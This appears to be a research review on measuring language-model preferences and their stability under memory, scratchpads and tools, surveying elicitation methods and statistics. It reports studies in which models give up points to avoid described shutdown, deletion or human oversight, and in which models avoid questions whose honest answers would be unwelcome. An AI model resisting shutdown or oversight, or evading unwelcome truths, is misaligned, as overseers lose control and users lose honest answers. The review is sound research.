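# Measuring whether the preferences of language model agents stay stable when memory, scratchpads and tools change

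## Preferences, agents and external aids

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. When people repeatedly offer a model the same choice between two tasks, it will often pick one more than the other, a tendency researchers call a preference. Researchers make many of their measurements by asking a model a question in an otherwise empty conversation, without external aids. But companies and individuals increasingly run models with saved notes, space to write out their reasoning and access to other software, and it is an open question how far preferences measured without these aids carry over.

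Suppose someone asks a model to choose between putting eighty names in alphabetical order and writing ten one-sentence metaphors. Without memory, a scratchpad or tools, the model picks the metaphors nine times out of ten. The person then adds notes from earlier sessions, including one that records how pleased the user was with a sorted list, and the model picks each job about half the time. When the person replaces the notes with a scratchpad for reasoning before answering, the model often writes that sorting is more useful and then chooses it. The person then supplies a tool that sorts names instantly, and the model chooses sorting nearly every time.

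These numbers are invented, but the tasks are real. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

### How an aid reaches the model

The model had the same weights in all four trials. Weights are the numbers set during training that determine how the model predicts the next word from the text it is given. The trials differed only in that text or in what the model could do with it.

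An agent is a language model together with the program, memory and tools that let it act over several steps. The program is the scaffold: it builds the model's prompts, passes on its tool calls and divides up the work. A memory store is text that the scaffold keeps between sessions. Before the model answers, the scaffold picks out some of the stored notes and puts them into the input alongside the question, and the model has no other access to its past sessions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of systems with lasting memory, point out that an agent can adapt to a user in this way without any change to its weights. They also describe how much a single note can do. A stored user preference can silently fix the settings with which the agent calls another program, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search through the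 store ranks it higher. (The preference in such a note belongs to the user. Once it sits in the model's input it can still push the model's own choices around.)

A tool is software that the model can call, such as a web search or a calculator. The scaffold describes the available tools in the model's input. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the input for the next step. Tools can also change the options the model is choosing between. A sorting tool, for example, makes a long, dull job short, so a model that chooses sorting more often when it has the tool may be responding to the easier job, with the same preferences as before.

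A scratchpad is space where the model writes reasoning or notes before making a choice. Each word it writes there becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next. Saved notes stay the same from trial to trial unless somebody edits them, but a scratchpad's contents vary, so two runs of the same question can have different text in context when the model chooses.

During a conversation, the software stores intermediate results of the model's computation in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every word. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, showed that this cache can carry information that is not in the text. They had models write passages about two "zones" with meaningless labels. They then ran the same passages through the model again and, for one zone only, added to its internal activity a pattern derived from descriptions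 of pleasant or unpleasant states. After switching the pattern off, they asked the model to pick a zone. The visible text was identical across conditions, yet in five of the seven models the pleasant pattern clearly shifted choices towards the zone and the unpleasant one shifted them away. Nobody adds such patterns in an ordinary agent, and rereading the same text rebuilds more or less the same cache, so for practical purposes notes and tools affect the agent's choices through text.

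### What counts as a preference, and as a stable one

"Preference" here means a disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang and colleagues adopt that definition so that they need not settle whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Berg and Kaiser likewise write that it remains unclear whether any experience accompanies the effect, even though they built their pattern from passages about feelings such as contentment and dread.

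A stated preference is what a model says it would prefer when asked, and a revealed preference is what it chooses when it must then carry out the choice. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model names its chosen task on the first line of its answer and then has to start on it. They don't count an earlier study's trolley-problem scenarios as revealed preference because the models in that study never faced a choice with consequences. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with what they did in a virtual environment and found reliable correlations. Other researchers cited by Wang and colleagues found a substantial gap between the values models profess and the actions they take, so one kind of evidence can't replace the other without checking that the two agree.

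Describing what a model prefers also takes more than one choice. A preference profile is the model's ordering of a fixed set of options, or its scores for them, and it can be consistent in two quite different ways.

Coherence is agreement among the choices made within one configuration, which is a particular combination of model, scaffold and aids. Suppose a model chooses once between each pair of three tasks, which are sorting names, writing metaphors and explaining a concept. Its three choices can form eight patterns. Six of them fit some ranking of the tasks, and the other two are cycles, such as preferring sorting to metaphors, metaphors to explaining, and explaining to sorting. A model that chose by coin flip would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues measure coherence by how often three options picked at random form a cycle, and found that more capable models produce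 fewer cycles.

Stability is agreement between a model's profiles in different configurations. The table gives made-up choices for the same three tasks in two configurations.

| Choice offered | Bare chatbot picks | With saved notes, picks |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting or metaphors | Metaphors | Sorting |
| Sorting or explaining | Explaining | Sorting |
| Metaphors or explaining | Explaining | Explaining |
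| Resulting order | Explaining, metaphors, sorting | Sorting, explaining, metaphors |

Neither column contains a cycle, so the model's preferences are coherent in both. But the columns agree on only one of the three pairs, and the task that came last without the notes comes first with them. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so this agreement is below chance. A researcher who tested only for coherence would miss the change in ranking.

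A preference profile includes the strength of preferences as well as their order. Suppose a model picks metaphors over sorting in 95 of 100 trials as a bare chatbot and in 55 of 100 with notes. The order is the same, but the model now chooses the dull sorting task 45 per cent of the time instead of 5. Wang and colleagues define strength as the average distance of the choice probabilities from an even split, which for this one pair falls from 0.45 to 0.05. Conversely, a model that goes from 52 picks to 48 reverses its order but hardly changes its behaviour. Counting reversals therefore makes a nearly indifferent model look unstable and misses a strong preference that has mostly faded.

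### Whose preference it is

The weights stayed the same throughout the sorting example, although it is natural to say that "the model" changed its preference. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports that Long and colleagues (2026) separate three entities that a test may fail to distinguish: the model (the set of weights), the instance (one running conversation) and the persona (a character with recognisable traits that the model takes on, such as the helpful assistant). An agent's preference could also belong to the whole scaffolded system, including its memory and tools.

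Whether the preference changed in the example depends on what it belongs to. If it belongs to the weights, it can only be a conditional preference (metaphors without a tool, sorting with one), and that preference never changed. If it belongs to the scaffolded system, the notes are part of that system, so removing them produces a different one. Separate conversations are separate instances, so they had no shared preference to lose. Only a persona that appears in all four trials could be said to have changed its preference.

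Contributors to Lawfare attribute beliefs and desires to an instance of a model rather than to its weights. They note that, with the right prompting, one instance may behave like a thoughtful research assistant and another like a political zealot, so the weights have no single continuous set of beliefs and desires. This is a good argument against choosing the weights, but it gives less support for choosing the instance, because one conversation can also contain several personas. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two views that use the persona as the unit instead. On the instance-persona view, the candidate mind is a stretch of one conversation during which the model stays in one persona. On the model-persona view, it is all such stretches together, across every conversation with the same model.

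Experiments on internal activity give the persona views some support but do not settle the matter. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the researchers trained a probe, a simple predictor that reads a model's internal activity, on the choices the model made as its usual assistant. The probe predicted the choices of other personas much better than a baseline that assumed they would choose as the assistant does. So personas have different preferences but share some of the machinery behind them. The researchers found no clear set of preferences towards which all personas tended. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a different method and found that roleplay personas keep a core of features associated with the assistant, while characters in stories do not. It leaves open whether preferences persist from one persona to another.

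Models can also adopt different accounts of what they are. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) summarises work by Douglas and colleagues (2026), who distinguish six coherent framings of an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective of all instances running at once, the lineage of successive versions, the character, and the scaffolded system. The experiments accompanying *The Artificial Self*, a paper on the boundaries of AI identity, tested whether models favour some of these framings. The experimenters gave each of 13 models a system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of its input) that either assigned it one of the six identities or only gave its name and called it an AI assistant. They then asked it to rate a possible switch to each alternative.

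Models with the minimal prompt preferred to switch 84 per cent of the time. Models with one of the six full identities ranked their current one first in 75 to 96 per cent of trials, depending on the identity, although GPT-5.2 never did so when its identity was the collective. When given the minimal prompt, 11 of the 13 models rated the character framing highest. The appeal of the identity on offer accounted for 22 to 55 per cent of the variation in the ratings, depending on the model, and the identity already assigned accounted for 15 to 55 per cent.

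A companion experiment with 15 models makes it unlikely that wording alone drove the ratings. A complete rewrite of the weights identity scored 0.58 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 for the original, while a version with planted contradictions scored −1.72. However, these are stated preferences from a single question, and a model that follows instructions may rate highly whatever identity its instructions give it. The result still matters for agents because the scaffold supplies the system prompt, and a paragraph there about what the agent is can change the preferences it reports even when its memory and tools stay the same.

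A cautious researcher would attribute a measured preference only to the configuration that produced it. Attributing it to the model's weights would require finding the same preference across many configurations, and attributing it to a persona would require finding it wherever that persona appears.

### What rests on stability

The most obvious use of a preference measurement is to predict how an agent will behave on real tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model which prefers some tasks may steer users towards them or put less effort into others. If saved notes can change the order of a model's preferences, predictions made by testing the model without notes will be wrong for agents that keep them, which are the agents people give long tasks to.

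Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid questions with a high risk of harm. This is reassuring about an agent's safety only if the agent still avoids them when it has tools and memory. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model without stable preferences is open to Dutch-booking, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. The usual example is an agent with cyclic preferences, but a coherent agent can also be exploited if its preferences depend on its notes. Suppose it prefers X to Y when its notes are present, and Y to X when they are absent. Whoever controls the notes can charge a small fee for each swap and repeat the trades as often as they like.

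In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of models it retires, interviewing each model before retirement about the retirement and its successors, and publishing the answers. It had already given Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end distressing conversations. Hung argues that the retirement commitments and the exit option both depend on measuring what a model prefers. The bargains with AI systems that the research organisation Eleos AI discusses in *Research priorities for AI welfare* would also require this measurement, because their benefits and drawbacks depend on what the systems want and how consistently they want it. Tagliabue and Dung think that satisfied preferences could serve as a measurable proxy for welfare in some current systems, but say they are uncertain whether their own methods capture welfare at all. Even if that doubt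 were resolved, an interview with a model without external aids could record a preference that the same model would not express when running as an agent with a year of stored notes.

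## How preferences are elicited from a language model

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model prefers, because the model can answer the same question differently on the next try. Researchers therefore ask it many similar questions and turn the answers into scores. An instrument is a prompt format and a rule for scoring the answers. Most instruments suit a chatbot without notes or tools, and several have faults that could be mistaken for a change in preference once notes or tools are added.

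### Choosing between described outcomes

A common format is the forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and showed them to models two at a time. Their prompt first introduces the options as observations about the state of the world, then gives the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and the two events, labelled A and B. The model has to reply with one letter. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options so that a model with a habit of answering "A" would not appear to prefer whatever came first.

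Five hundred events make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers' program focused on pairs whose events had similar scores so far and had appeared in few comparisons.

To compute the scores, they used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of choice in which the value of an option varies from one occasion to the next. Each event x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the value moves around that average. If the values follow bell curves and vary independently, the chance that the model picks x over y is

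P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose the kayak has an average value of 1.0, a horse has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The averages differ by 0.6 and the square root is also 0.6, so the result is Φ(1), and the model should pick the kayak 84 per cent of the time. In practice the calculation runs the other way: the researchers know the choices, and a computer searches for the averages and variances that reproduce them best.

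Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of events formed a cycle, and the fitted scores predicted choices left out of the fit better than they did for small models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, reworded the request or relabelled the options.

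In one check, which comes close to an agent's situation, they asked the preference question after a software repair task that included code and the model's proposed fix. Both models' scores hardly changed, so a long stretch of unrelated technical text doesn't necessarily disturb the measurement. The check didn't cover notes about the model's own earlier choices, or tools that make one option easier.

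The main weakness of the format is that the model's answer has no consequences. A model that chooses the kayak does not receive it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences.

### Exchange rates

The same scores can be used to estimate how much of one thing a model would trade for another. Mazeika and colleagues described different quantities of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the resulting scores:

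U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the quantity, a is how steeply the score rises with quantity, and b is the score for a single unit. The quantities at which two goods have equal scores give the exchange rate between them. This method implies that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers point out that a model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

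These exchange rates are fragile because they depend heavily on the slope a. When two goods have the same slope, the rate between them is e raised to the power of (the difference in b) / a. If the difference in b is 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 to 1 with a slope of 1, but about 10 to 1 with a slope of 0.2. A slight preference between countries will therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model scores ten lives and a hundred lives almost alike. The researchers left out goods whose scores fitted the curve badly, but a nearly flat curve can fit very well. If a scratchpad made a model's scores depend more on the number of lives, its exchange rates could shrink severalfold while its ranking of the countries stayed the same.

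### Scores that allow for position

Wang and colleagues used a different statistical model, called Bradley-Terry, which gives each option a single score β and no variance of its own. They added a term α for position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears. The model works in log-odds. If a language model picks an option 90 times and rejects it 10 times, the odds are 9 and the log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.20. For options i and j,

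log-odds of picking i = β(i) − β(j) + α, if i comes first

log-odds of picking i = β(i) − β(j) − α, if i comes second

Suppose researchers ask a model to choose between a metaphor task and a sorting task 200 times, listing each task first in half the trials. The model picks the metaphor task in 90 of the 100 trials where it is listed first, and in 60 of the 100 where it is listed second. The log-odds of picking it are therefore 2.20 and 0.41. The difference between the two tasks' scores is half the sum of these log-odds, or 1.30, and the position bias is half the difference between them, or 0.90.

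Wang and colleagues then convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174. Metaphors score 226 points higher than sorting (+113 and −113 if the scores are centred on zero). Without position bias, the model would pick metaphors about 79 per cent of the time. With more than two tasks, the equations rarely all hold at once, so a computer looks for the scores that fit best. It also pulls the scores slightly towards zero, because a task that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score.

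Real position biases can be far larger than the one in this example. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 Elo points towards the option it saw first, which multiplies the odds of picking that option by 257. If the same model preferred metaphors to sorting by 226 points, it would pick metaphors only about once in 70 trials when they came second. The formula can correct for such a bias, but the corrected score depends on the few answers in which the model picks the second option.

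Researchers disagree about what the bias means. Mazeika and colleagues think that models use it to express indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and scores based on such averages predicted choices better. The car example is persuasive, but the better prediction is not strong evidence for their explanation, because averaging would remove the effect of a meaningless habit of answering "A" just as well.

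Wang and colleagues count position bias against a model when they measure coherence, because they consider choices that go in circles incoherent whatever the cause. Their finding that more capable models have fewer cycles partly depends on this decision. When they removed the models with strong position biases, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions, but for work tasks it weakened to −0.25 among the remaining 13 models and was no longer statistically significant.

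Position bias also varies with the set-up. In the same experiments, it was smaller on average in models that reasoned before answering, and it tended to be larger for long task descriptions than for short questions. A scratchpad or a page of saved notes could therefore change how often a model picks the first option without changing what it prefers. Anyone comparing a model with and without an aid needs to show the options in both orders and estimate the bias separately for each condition.

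### Raising the price step by step

A forced choice doesn't directly measure how much a model would give up to get what it prefers. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted a method from animal research, in which scientists test how much discomfort, such as cold, an animal will put up with for better food. In their text version, a language model is told to get as many points as possible, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", rated from 1 to 10. A companion game has no pain, but picking 2 brings pleasure.

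They ran each rating 50 times and fitted a curve to the choices:

P(picks 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × intensity)))

The switch point is the intensity at which the curve crosses one half, which is −β₀/β₁. If β₀ is 6 and β₁ is −1.5, the switch point is 4, and the model picks option 3 about 82 per cent of the time at intensity 3 and about 18 per cent of the time at intensity 5.

All nine models picked 3 every time when the game included no pain or pleasure. Four of them showed at least one clear trade-off, in which most answers switched after the pain or pleasure passed some level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid strong pain but ignored pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at every level, so it had no switch point to measure. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the model to avoid anything that sounds dangerous. If so, we cannot tell from the game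 whether it also has an aversion that grows with the intensity of the pain.

The method also relies on the model reading the scale as intended. When the researchers replaced the numbers with words, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating".

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with things that could happen to an AI system: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. They used free time as the pleasant option. They tested eight models on all six consequences, with 50 answers at each intensity from 0 to 10. In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, choices changed with intensity to a statistically significant degree. By their stricter standard, only five combinations were coherent. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.1 took the points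 when the intensity of deletion was zero and gave them up at any higher intensity.

The true number of orderly responses is probably between five and 23. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to move in one direction across all eleven levels, either smoothly or with a sharp jump. But with 50 answers per level, two neighbouring levels with the same underlying rate of 50 per cent will typically differ by around ten percentage points by chance, so a model with a perfectly orderly preference could easily fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other as capability restrictions grew, yet was classed as "weak" because its path was irregular. The looser count can include changes that are statistically significant but too small to matter. Some fitted switch points are also meaningless, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68.83 for oversight on a scale that stops at 10.

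The model is never actually shut down in these games, so they share the weakness of the kayak question. The games also begin by telling the model to maximise points, so a model that picks 3 may only be following that instruction. The switch point measures how bad a described consequence must be before it outweighs the instruction. If an agent's scaffold adds "always complete the user's goal" to the system prompt, its switch point could be much higher even though its aversion to deletion is the same.

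### Comparing words with movements

Tagliabue and Dung reasoned that separate measures of preference are more likely to be measuring the same thing if they agree. They first invited Anthropic's models to talk about whatever they liked, using three differently worded prompts 100 times each. A language model extracted keywords from the replies, and the researchers used the most frequent themes to choose each model's favourite topics.

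They then built a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks and one had criticism of the model. The contents of the rooms changed places between sessions, so that a habit of choosing the same door would not look like a preference for a topic. Each session opened with a tour in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter and wrote a short impression of each room. After that it could move around, read letters or go back to the hallway. In later sessions the researchers attached costs and rewards to these choices to see whether the model would still make the same ones.

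This experiment is closer to an agent's working conditions than the single questions are, because the model acts over many steps with a record of what it has already done. At each step, the program supplied the model's impressions of the rooms and up to 100 of its latest actions. With this record in its input, the model might visit the coding room ten times by making ten separate decisions, or by making one and then continuing the pattern nine times. Statistics that treat the visits as independent would therefore overstate how certain the preference is.

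Words and behaviour agreed more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. In a second experiment, the models answered a wellbeing questionnaire on things like autonomy and purpose in life, and their answers generally changed when the researchers altered the prompt without altering its meaning. Tagliabue and Dung note that a mismatch between words and behaviour is harder to interpret than a match. It could mean that the model has no stable preference, that it can't report the preference it has, or that one of the two measures is faulty.

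### Choices the model has to carry out

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments covering 20 models from ten providers. In each experiment, the model had to start on the task it picked.

In the tedium experiment, the longer list always had twice as many items as the shorter one. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words, and the creative tasks were writing crossword clues, joke expansions of acronyms and metaphors. For each kind of task, the researchers plotted how often a model chose the shorter list against how much text the task required. They compared the averages for tedious and creative tasks over the range of lengths the model had produced. Models usually preferred the shorter list more strongly for tedious tasks than for creative ones even at the same output length, so a general preference for writing less does not explain the difference.

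The gap grew with capability among the nine models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83), and less clearly among the nine that never do (0.58, which could be chance). But "tedium aversion" may not be the right name for it. All three tedious tasks have answers that can be marked right or wrong, and none of the creative ones do, so a model that avoided long lists because it was likely to make a mistake would behave the same way.

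The second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories. People had posted 180 of them on the question-and-answer site Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. To make these, the researchers let models write about anything they wanted, then had a language model invent questions that would prompt similar answers. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept and requests for troubleshooting. Product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 Elo points apart, which means the top category would be preferred to the bottom one about 97 per cent of the time.

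The evidence suggests that models choose questions whose answers resemble what they write when nobody gives them a topic. The label "leisure" is less accurate because it implies time off from work. One of the 20 leisure questions asks what is so special about fungi that scientists are only now discovering, and it could have gone into the concept-explanation category, which was the models' second favourite.

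The researchers also labelled a larger set of 514 questions by 15 features, including how unwelcome an honest answer would be to the person asking. Questions rated high on this feature scored 310 Elo points lower than otherwise similar questions rated low, which means a model would choose the high-rated question only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, meaning that the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. That is a reasonable reading, though the models themselves supplied the labels and agreed with one another only moderately. The experiment also measured only whether models avoid such questions when they have an alternative, not whether they answer dishonestly when they don't.

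The third experiment used 180 jobs from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks across nine industries. Models ranked professional, scientific and technical work highest and real estate lowest. They agreed less about jobs than about questions. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for industries and 0.79 for question categories.

The researchers also recorded what models do when they are not given tasks to choose between. Each model wrote 20 pieces on any subject it chose, and 336 of the 400 were contemplative in tone. Memory and attention were among the most common subjects. Each model also had 20 sessions of "free time" in an empty virtual computer with a command line (Bash), web search and a tool for fetching web pages. Each session lasted up to ten turns, and the model could end it early.

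Given these tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models got confused by the tools and stopped early. More capable models made more tool calls and covered more topics in a session.

The difference between the essays and the sessions with tools is relevant to whether preferences survive a change of tools, but it can't show whether they do, because the prompts also differed. The essay prompt invited the model to write about anything it wanted, while the prompt for the sessions with tools told it that it had free time and could do whatever it liked. The difference does show that what models do when left alone depends on the set-up. The researchers based the leisure questions on the essays. If they had used the sessions with tools instead, the questions would probably have included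 more requests for fractals and fewer for reflections on memory.

### Whether these choices count as revealed

Wang and colleagues say that all three experiments measure revealed preference because the model has to do what it picks. Their argument is convincing for the word lists and the questions. For example, a model that picks 160 temperature conversions has to write out 160 results in the same reply.

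The GDPval experiment is less clear-cut. To save money, the researchers cut off each reply at 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is enough to start a professional job but not to finish one. They argue that this makes no difference because the limit isn't visible to the model when it chooses. They are right that the cutoff itself can't affect the choice, since the model names its choice on the first line.

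A more serious problem is that a capable model could reasonably conclude from other parts of the GDPval prompt that it was answering a survey. The prompt tells the model that it will be assigned one of the two jobs and that the experimenters would first like to know which it prefers, which is the wording of a stated-preference question. It also tells the model that the files needed for some jobs will arrive "at the time of completion", but then tells it to begin work, so it would have to start those jobs without the files. The GDPval results therefore fall somewhere between stated and revealed preference.

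In all three experiments, a model that does not reason first chooses before it has done any of the work. At that point, the only difference from a stated-preference test is that the prompt includes an instruction to carry on. The experiments all include this instruction, so they cannot separate its effect. Researchers could test whether the instruction matters by giving models the same pairs with and without it.

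The researchers compare their design to economics experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. A model has that reason only if doing the task it likes less makes it worse off, which is part of what the experiment is meant to establish.

### The gap between stated and revealed preference

The apparent size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends partly on what researchers call revealed. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for choices in detailed moral dilemmas that the model reads about but never has to act on. By the standard of Wang and colleagues, those choices are still stated preferences. The table shows what follows a choice in each kind of test.

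| Test | What the model chooses between | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Described events | Two possible states of the world | Nothing |
| Points game | More points or avoiding a described harm | Nothing |
| Rooms of letters | Places to go and letters to read | It sees the room or answers the letter |
| Word lists and questions | Two tasks | It does the task |
| GDPval jobs | Two professional tasks | It starts, and the reply stops at 300 tokens |
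| Moral dilemmas | Two actions in a story | Nothing |

Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they asked the models which of two conflicting values should take priority, then ranked the values by how often each one won. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each action is labeled with the values that support it. When a model chose an action, the values supporting it each got a win and the values supporting the other action each got a loss. They used an Elo calculation to turn these wins and losses into a second ranking. They then compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

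They then changed which answers the model could give. In the forced version, it had to pick a side. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends.

When neither half of the test allowed neutral answers, the correlation between the two halves varied widely across models. When the researchers allowed neutral answers for stated preferences only, the correlation rose for most models, including from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they allowed neutral answers in both halves, it dropped to around zero or below for many models.

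The reason is how the rankings were built. A model may firmly put truthfulness above creativity but have no view on whether privacy matters more than respect. If it has to choose between privacy and respect, it will pick one for some trivial reason, such as which comes first, and that pick will count as much as the firm one. Letting the model answer "it depends" removes the arbitrary pick and leaves a ranking based on views it actually holds. In the dilemmas, though, many models answered "equal" or "it depends" so often that few decisive choices remained. A ranking of 16 values based on so few choices is mostly noise, so it can't be expected to correlate with anything else.

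So the low figure is poor evidence that models act against their professed values. The high figure is also limited. Every model gave neutral answers to at least 48 per cent of the stated-preference questions, so the correlation of 0.7 measures agreement only on the comparisons where Llama gave a non-neutral answer.

The protocol can determine whether a trend with capability appears. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had a smaller gap between stated and revealed preferences when neutral answers were allowed only for stated preferences (capability and agreement had a correlation of 0.58). When neutral answers were not allowed for either, there was no significant relationship.

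Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices in the dilemmas match its own ranking of the values by putting that ranking in its system prompt, with an instruction to follow it strictly. A few models became more consistent, but many became less so, including the Claude models. Storing a list of an agent's values in its memory may likewise fail to make its choices match those values.

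### When the model declines to choose

Some models refuse to answer even when the prompt offers no such option, and the researcher must decide how to count the refusals. Suppose that in 100 trials a model picks metaphors 40 times, picks sorting 20 times and refuses 40 times. If the researcher leaves out the refusals, the model picks metaphors 67 per cent of the time. Counting each refusal as half a vote for either side gives 60 per cent. Counting refusals as failures to pick metaphors gives 40 per cent, which reverses the apparent preference.

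Keeling and colleagues counted a refusal as a decision not to maximise points, which affects their result for Claude 3 Opus in the version of the pleasure game that used words instead of numbers. The model refused to play in 39 of 50 runs when the pleasure was "intense" and in all 50 when it was "extremely intense". In one refusal it objected that the game could seem to endorse addictive behaviour. Because refusals were counted this way, the fitted curve shows the model giving up more points as the pleasure increases, and a reader who saw only the curve could mistake the refusals for a preference for more intense pleasure.

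Refusals matter even more when researchers compare configurations, because the way they are scored can determine whether a preference appears to weaken or strengthen. Suppose the model in the earlier example now has saved notes describing the tasks as harmless, so it stops refusing and splits those 40 trials evenly between metaphors and sorting. Its measured preference for metaphors falls from 67 to 60 per cent if refusals are left out of the score, but rises from 40 to 60 per cent if they count as failures to pick metaphors. Researchers can make the change clear by reporting how often the model declined in each configuration, separately from what it chose when it answered.

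## Separating a stable preference from the test and the circumstances

When a model reverses its choice between a metaphor task and a sorting task after saved notes are added, the notes may have changed its preference, but two other explanations need to be ruled out first. The test may be so sensitive to small details that the result would have changed anyway, or the notes may have changed the choice the model faced. Researchers have measured the first problem directly, while the second requires careful experimental design. Most of the examples below come from studies of task success or safety scores, not preferences.

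### How much of a result comes from the instrument

Published studies of AI preferences disagree, but they used different models, outcomes and instruments, so readers cannot tell which difference is responsible. In August 2026 Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes were things that could happen to a model, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing its memory between conversations. Hung tested eight models on every outcome with five instruments and five repeats, producing 11,400 scored answers. The instruments were a forced choice, two versions of the points game (one with intensity in numbers, the other in words), a direct request for an exchange rate, and a request to predict which of two options the model was about to choose.

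Hung analysed the answers with generalisability theory, a statistical method used in educational testing. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, illustrate it with a clinical exam, where a student's mark depends on the examiner, the case and the person playing the patient as well as on the student. Each of these outside influences is called a facet. If every student meets every examiner, a statistician can work out how much of the variation in marks comes from the students, how much from the examiners, and how much from particular examiners being hard on particular students.

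In Hung's study, models replace students, and each model's "mark" is its profile over all 15 outcomes. The facets are the instrument and the repeat. Three variance components determine how far a model's profile can be trusted.

| Component | Variance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | Differences between models' profiles that hold across instruments |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | Differences between models' profiles that change with the instrument |
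| Residual | 0.3279 | Differences between repeats of the same question |

The first two add up to 0.2242, and 0.1963 is 87.6 per cent of that, so most of the difference between one model's profile and another's depends on which instrument the researcher uses.

The generalisability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in a measured profile that a fresh set of instruments and repeats would reproduce:

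G = σ²(mo) / [ σ²(mo) + σ²(mio)/I + σ²(res)/(I × R) ]

σ²(mo), σ²(mio) and σ²(res) are the three variances in the order the table lists them, I is the number of instruments and R is the number of repeats per instrument. With five instruments and five repeats of each, the denominator is 0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131, and G is 0.348.

| Instruments | Repeats with each | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
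| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |
| 38 | 5 | about 0.80 |

A study with one instrument and one repeat would reproduce only about a twentieth of the variance in its own profile. Unlimited repeats with the same instrument would raise that share only to 0.124 (0.0279/0.2242). *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit for benchmarks graded by a language model, where adding questions does not reduce one part of the error.

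To check whether the estimators could produce a high figure by chance, Hung ran them on 200 simulated studies in which each model had one profile and all the instruments measured it. The instrument's apparent share averaged 27.8 per cent in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2 per cent. Removing any one instrument or any one model from the real data left the share between 78 and 93 per cent.

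The analysis needed a score in every cell, so Hung had to drop three of the eight models. Hermes often ran into the length limit, Claude answered exactly zero to every scored exchange-rate question, and Llama also had gaps. Gemini stayed in, although it answered zero to 96 per cent of the exchange-rate questions. Its profile on that instrument must rest on the few other answers, which would make the instruments look less consistent than they are. But the share stays above 80 per cent even without the exchange-rate instrument, so this is not the main explanation.

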